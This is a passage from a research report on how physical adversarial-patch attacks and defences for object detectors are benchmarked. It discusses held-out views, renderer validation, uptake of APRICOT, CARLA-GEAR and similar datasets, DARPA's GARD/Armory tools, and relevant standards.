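An attack that the defender didn't train on can expose this. In an appendix, Hingun and colleagues tested the defended YOLOF with other attacks. The success rate was at most 12.7% with DPatch and 17.7% with RP2. The defended Faster R-CNN showed the opposite pattern, with 5.1% for DPatch and 2.3% for RP2. An unfamiliar attack isn't always stronger, but a tester can't know without trying it. Unfamiliar attacks can also differ in form. The adversarial shirts and trousers mentioned earlier got past several defences with a pattern that covers much of the body instead of a single square.

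#### Held-out conditions

The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep part of the test secret. An organiser could publish the ranges of distance, angle and light along with half of the views, and use the other half only for the final score. If a patch does much better on the public views than on the secret ones, its makers have tuned it to the public views. Simulators make this easy because a new seed produces new traffic and new positions within the same ranges.

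Views from outside the published ranges instead test how far the attack or defence generalises. A good test would report this score separately, since a patch may fail at 15 metres even if nobody tuned it to the test.

Every score the organiser returns reveals a little about the secret views, so it helps to limit the number of attempts and replace the views from time to time. Replacing all of them would make old and new results impossible to compare, but results can still be compared on any views that stay the same each year.

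#### A small matched physical sample

To find errors in the renderer itself, the tester has to print the patch and recreate some of the rendered views, because held-out renderings contain the same errors. A random sample of views from the benchmark can reveal where the renderer underestimates an attack, which a sample of only successful rendered attacks can't.

Suppose a tester recreates 100 views, with these results:

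| | Printed patch succeeds | Printed patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered patch succeeds | 35 | 15 |
| Rendered patch fails | 5 | 45 |

The rendered patch succeeds in 50 views and the printed one in 40. They disagree in 20 views, and in 15 of those only the rendered patch succeeds. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the renderer probably makes the patch look too strong.

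The sample can also correct the full benchmark. The printed patch works in 35 of the 50 views where rendering predicts success (70%), and in 5 of the 50 where it predicts failure (10%). If the rendered success rate over all 5,000 views in the benchmark is 48%, the estimated physical rate is

$$0.48 \cdot 70\% + 0.52 \cdot 10\% \approx 39\%$$

The correction applies to this patch, printer and camera. It also assumes that the 100 views are independent, which the decal photographs were not.

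A tester can use the same photographs to improve the renderer. *Sim2Real Predictivity* suggests adjusting a simulator's settings until its results correlate as strongly as possible with real ones. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), a general benchmark predicted robots' results less well than simulations that copied the real set-up more closely. A tester who adjusts the renderer this way needs new photographs to check it independently, because it has been fitted to the old ones.

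Checking a ranking requires a physical sample that includes the competitors as well. PAD fell behind other defences in the physical test by Zheng and colleagues, and only the results for those defences could show which one to choose instead.

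## How widely the shared tests are used

A shared test makes results comparable only if several groups run it. A citation is weak evidence of use, because it may be a single line in a review of earlier work. It is better evidence if another group runs the test, especially one with no ties to the test's makers. A test has become routine when most new papers report a score on it and readers notice when one is missing. Use is most firmly established when a funder, buyer or regulator requires the test.

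By this measure, uptake is low. Other groups have used APRICOT, CARLA-GEAR and ImageNet-Patch, but none appears to have become routine. No outside use of REAP, DCI or PADetBench was found, though some may exist, since a paper can use a benchmark without naming it in its title or abstract. DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closest to requiring a shared test, but only for teams it was funding.

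### Tests that other groups have run

The clearest outside use of APRICOT is in the 2021 defence paper *Segment and Complete*. Liu and colleagues knew of no other public set of physical attacks on object detectors at the time. They used APRICOT as intended, to compare their defence with several others, and targeted attacks succeeded least often against theirs. Adversarial training did slightly worse than no defence, perhaps because the model had trained on COCO images that look different from APRICOT's. The comparison was not fully independent, because the DARPA programme that distributed APRICOT also funded the defence.

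CARLA-GEAR has a more independent user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, present a defence that moves the camera to look at a scene from other angles. A fixed set of photographs can't test this, because nobody can turn the camera after the picture has been taken. Wu and colleagues therefore ran their defence in 360 CARLA-GEAR scenes with patches on billboards. The table gives the mean average precision of the detector Mask R-CNN without an attack and under three attack methods:

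| Attack | No defence | *Embodied Active Defense* | *Segment and Complete* | PatchZero | LGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 45.8% |
| MIM | 30.6% | 39.4% | 33.3% | 33.2% | 36.5% |
| TIM | 34.2% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| SIB | 31.2% | 39.5% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 36.4% |

The results for *Segment and Complete* show why outside tests are useful. Under MIM, the undefended detector loses 16.0 points, and this defence restores 2.7, or 17%. In the original paper's digital test on COCO, with 100-by-100-pixel patches, it restored 30.6 of 34.6 lost points, or 88%. The two tests differ in detector, images and patches, and Wu and colleagues retrained the part that finds the patches, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is more typical. But a reader who knew only the original paper would expect far more from the defence than it delivered on the billboards.

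The winning defence also has an advantage that the table doesn't account for, because it uses several views of each scene while the others work on single images. In a separate test on face recognition, Wu and colleagues included a control that combined several views from random camera movements. Against three of the four standard attacks, these extra views alone cut the attack success rate from about 100% to between 4% and 8%. Against the fourth, which was designed to withstand changes of viewpoint, the rate was still 77%. The billboard test has no such control, so some of the defence's gain in that test may come from having more views rather than from choosing them well.

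Kumar and Agarwal reused ImageNet-Patch in a different way, building a new dataset from its ten finished patches in 2026. They pasted each patch onto 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 COCO photographs, which gave 40,000 images, and then added three kinds of noise to the test images to make another 48,000. They justify the work by saying that there is a lack of datasets for testing patch detectors, although they mention two, including ImageNet-Patch. The combination of patches and noise is new, but the dataset also gives the next team one more benchmark to choose from, and its patches have never been printed.

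### Citations, new tests and a small count

REAP shows how a benchmark can be cited without being used. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list it among four earlier studies that compared attacks on detectors, and it is the only one of the four with public code. They criticise it for not checking how closely its rendered images match real ones, but the edition presented at ICCV did compare the position and lighting of rendered patches with real photographs. They may have been describing the earlier edition, since they count two detectors and the ICCV edition has three.

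The abstract of their survey ends with a call for standard evaluation protocols, and others have since complained about the lack of them. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, find it almost impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly, because studies use different datasets, success measures and limits on how much an attacker may change. They propose a common benchmark, but it covers only digital attacks and leaves out patches, so it does not standardise physical tests.

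Earlier sections describe the physical tests in eight papers from 2025 and 2026. These tests used cardboard figures, a small research vehicle, model cars, 30 printed patches, seven household and roadside objects, A4 traffic signs, two actors in printed clothes, and scanned ballots. All eight teams made their own recordings, so none of these physical results comes from a public set of photographs.

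The sample is biased because most of these eight papers were included in this report for their physical set-ups. A random sample of papers on defences would probably include some that use APRICOT. Several of the eight also tested new patterns, which need new recordings even when a benchmark exists. The papers could still have followed a shared written protocol, but they differ even in basic choices such as distance and how to measure success.

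The table shows the highest level of use found for each test:

| Test | Highest level found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Run by another group | Liu and colleagues |
| CARLA-GEAR | Run by another group | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Patch | Patches reused in a new dataset | Kumar and Agarwal |
| REAP | Cited | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DCI | Used again by its makers | Longer version of the 2023 study |
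| PADetBench | Used again by its makers | Journal version of 2025 |

PADetBench is only two years old, so it has had less time to find users than APRICOT, which appeared in 2019.

### GARD and Armory

The most serious attempt to create common tools was DARPA's programme GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). According to *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's test and evaluation office (DOT&E), existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the usual measures of robustness often had little to do with security. The programme set out to develop a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, produce defences against broad classes of attack, and evaluate those defences in realistic scenarios on a common testbed.

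The contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the tools. DARPA (2021) announced their public release in December of that year:

- Armory, the testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD.
- APRICOT supplies the photographs of printed patches.
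- The Self-Study repository from Google Research contains defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the release to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. DARPA's announcement describes APRICOT as letting users project things in 3D, but APRICOT is a set of finished photographs. The description may refer to DAPRICOT, whose green screens can be filled with any digital patch.

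Armory uses software to make evaluations comparable. A tester writes a configuration file for the evaluation, and Armory runs it in a container, a package that includes the software it needs. All attacks and defences connect to the testbed through the same ART interface, so the tester can replace one attack with another and leave everything else unchanged. PADetBench similarly keeps the same camera views for every pattern.

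#### Who used the tools

Most of the documented users belonged to GARD. Liu and colleagues, whose defence GARD funded, took a detector for aerial images from Armory. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published the defences they had submitted to the programme, along with model weights and tools for collecting CARLA images, but they do not accept outside contributions. GARD planned to evaluate its teams' defences on Armory, so those teams had a reason to use it that other researchers lacked.

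GARD has since ended, but Armory has a successor, which Two Six Technologies began developing in 2023 for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). MITRE describes JATIC as a suite of compatible software tools for testing AI models in the US Department of Defense. According to Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, the successor began as a copy of Armory and then changed radically. The company first kept it on a closed server because the Pentagon had not yet decided how to handle open-source code, and later released it publicly as "armory-library".

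*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), lists both Armory and ART among its test tools. This shows that the Pentagon offers them to its testers, but not that anyone has to use them or that a system must withstand a printed patch before the military buys it.

#### Whether Armory is still maintained

The original Armory is no longer maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page on a site that tracks open-source software, reproduces a notice that directs everyone outside GARD to the new library. The last release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* fixes one error in tests of poisoned training data.

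The table compares both versions with RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to digital attacks. The figures are from July and August 2025. A "star" is a user's bookmark, and a "fork" is a copy someone made to work on.

| | Original Armory | armory-library | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest code update | 19 January 2024 | 14 July 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| Stars | 183 | 18 | 735 |
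| Forks | 66 | 5 | 100 |
| Source | Ecosyste.ms | Ecosyste.ms | Ecosyste.ms |

Stars are a crude measure, and the new library had existed for only about two years. Issue reports are more informative. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, only five people had opened issues for armory-library, and four of them also wrote code for it. Thirteen people had opened issues for the original. The new library had 61 downloads in a month, which may include automatic ones. Three people had contributed code in the previous year, so development was still active in 2025, but few outsiders seem to have joined.

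It is also unclear how much of the physical testing carried over to the new library. Its description mentions ImageNet and COCO as examples of supported data, but not APRICOT, DAPRICOT or the CARLA scenarios. Two Six Technologies provides sample code in a separate package. A tester can presumably connect the old datasets, but would have to rebuild the scenarios that made Armory a shared physical test. Two Six Technologies' *armory library* presents the new version as a way to bring GARD's techniques to general users, which is a different aim from maintaining one fixed benchmark.

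### Why uptake is low

Nguyen and colleagues say that few studies compare attacks on detectors because many attacks have no public code and the available programs often need incompatible versions of other software. Armory-library can also cause version conflicts, because it requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART and a version of the scikit-learn library older than 1.2.0. A defence written for newer versions needs changes or a separate installation.

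Cost is also well documented, but it doesn't explain why researchers reuse the public datasets so little. Liu and colleagues call datasets of physical patches costly to create, and Nguyen and colleagues call real-world evaluation "exceptionally costly". These costs explain why there are few public datasets and why they are rarely updated. They should also make researchers more willing to reuse existing datasets, so something else must be discouraging reuse.

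The remaining explanations are inferences, since none of these sources asked researchers why they had passed over a shared test.

The age of the target models is probably the most important reason that defence papers make new patches. APRICOT's patches target three detectors from before 2020. When Liu and colleagues tried them on another Faster R-CNN in 2021, the targeted attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time even without a defence, which left a defence little to improve. Newer detectors may leave even less. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, though they didn't test patches. A fall from 2% to 1% would do little to persuade readers that a defence is useful.

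Benchmarks with a fixed set of objects also exclude many users. Someone who studies patches that hide people can't use APRICOT, whose patches make detectors report objects that aren't there, or REAP, which contains only road signs.

Simulator benchmarks also become outdated when the simulator changes. CARLA moved to a new generation of the Unreal game engine with version 0.10 in late 2024. The new engine handles light and materials differently, so the same patch in the same street may produce a different image. To compare new results with older ones, a team must either keep the old simulator running or repeat the old tests in the new one.

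Academic rewards probably matter too, because a new dataset can be the main contribution of a paper, while a score on an old one adds only one result.

#### What a public ranking adds

RobustBench removes several of these obstacles for digital attacks on classifiers. Its organisers test models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning, and publish the scores in one list. They also offer many of the ranked models for download. Researchers can see which result a new defence has to beat, and readers can check whether that defence is listed.

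We found no maintained ranking for physical patches comparable to RobustBench, perhaps partly because digital tests are easier to define. RobustBench can limit every attacker to the same small change per pixel and use software to compute a new attack for each model. A ranking based on APRICOT's old patches would overstate the robustness of new detectors, so the organisers would have to compute new patches for every model. REAP's software could do that for road signs, but a physical ranking would also require someone to print and photograph the patches each time.

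Successful rankings still need maintenance. RobustBench's code had not changed for five months when Ecosyste.ms recorded it. This may only mean the software was stable, since new results don't always require new code.

### Formal standards and legal requirements

The best-known formal standards on AI robustness don't prescribe a test with printed patches. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. It is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined range. Such a proof could cover a range of brightness or small pixel changes, but it would cover a printed patch only if someone could first describe mathematically everything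 that the patch, printer and camera might do to the image.

IEEE 3129, also from 2023, is closer to the subject. It sets out indicators and a framework for testing image-recognition services against common image corruptions and adversarial attacks. Its stated scope doesn't single out printed attacks, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The article doesn't mention patches or specify how to test for them, so a maker could take these measures without using any of the benchmarks discussed here.

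#### How biometrics tests physical fakes

Face and fingerprint recognition already have a standard for physical attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, published in 2017 and revised in 2023, covers "presentation attacks", in which someone shows the sensor a fake such as a printed face, a video on a screen or a silicone finger. It defines how to test how well a system detects these fakes and how to report the results.

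The central measure is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). The tester calculates it separately for each type of fake $s$, meaning fakes made by the same method:

$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{\text{fakes of type } s \text{ that the system classifies as genuine}}{\text{all fakes of type } s \text{ that the tester presents}}$$

Suppose a tester presents 100 printed photographs, 100 videos and 100 masks to a face-recognition system, which accepts 1, 4 and 40 of them, respectively, as genuine. The average error rate is 15%, but an attacker would buy a mask and succeed 40% of the time. Reporting the error rate for each type separately shows this weakness.

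Patch benchmarks could do the same. Most of PADetBench's vehicle attacks are weak, so their average result is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who picks the strongest one.

A system could achieve a perfect APCER by rejecting everybody. The standard therefore also measures the bona fide presentation classification error rate, the share of genuine users that the system mistakes for fakes. The counterpart in patch tests is a defence's effect on clean images.

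ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so certification schemes set their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, certifies biometric components after accredited laboratories test them. Its requirements draw on the standard and set maximum error rates. Commercial laboratories such as iBeta also test products against the standard and confirm the results in a letter. Manufacturers of biometric products therefore have a commercial reason to pay for physical tests that makers of object detectors mostly lack.

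A patch standard could reuse the reporting rules, but choosing the attacks would be harder. A fake finger copies the print that the system is meant to recognise, so a laboratory can make one without knowing how the software works. An adversarial patch exploits a particular model and may fail on another. A useful standard would have to specify the method for computing a new patch, including how much access to the model the laboratory gets and how long it may spend on the attack. Without those rules, a laboratory that made a weak patch could certify a vulnerable detector as safe.
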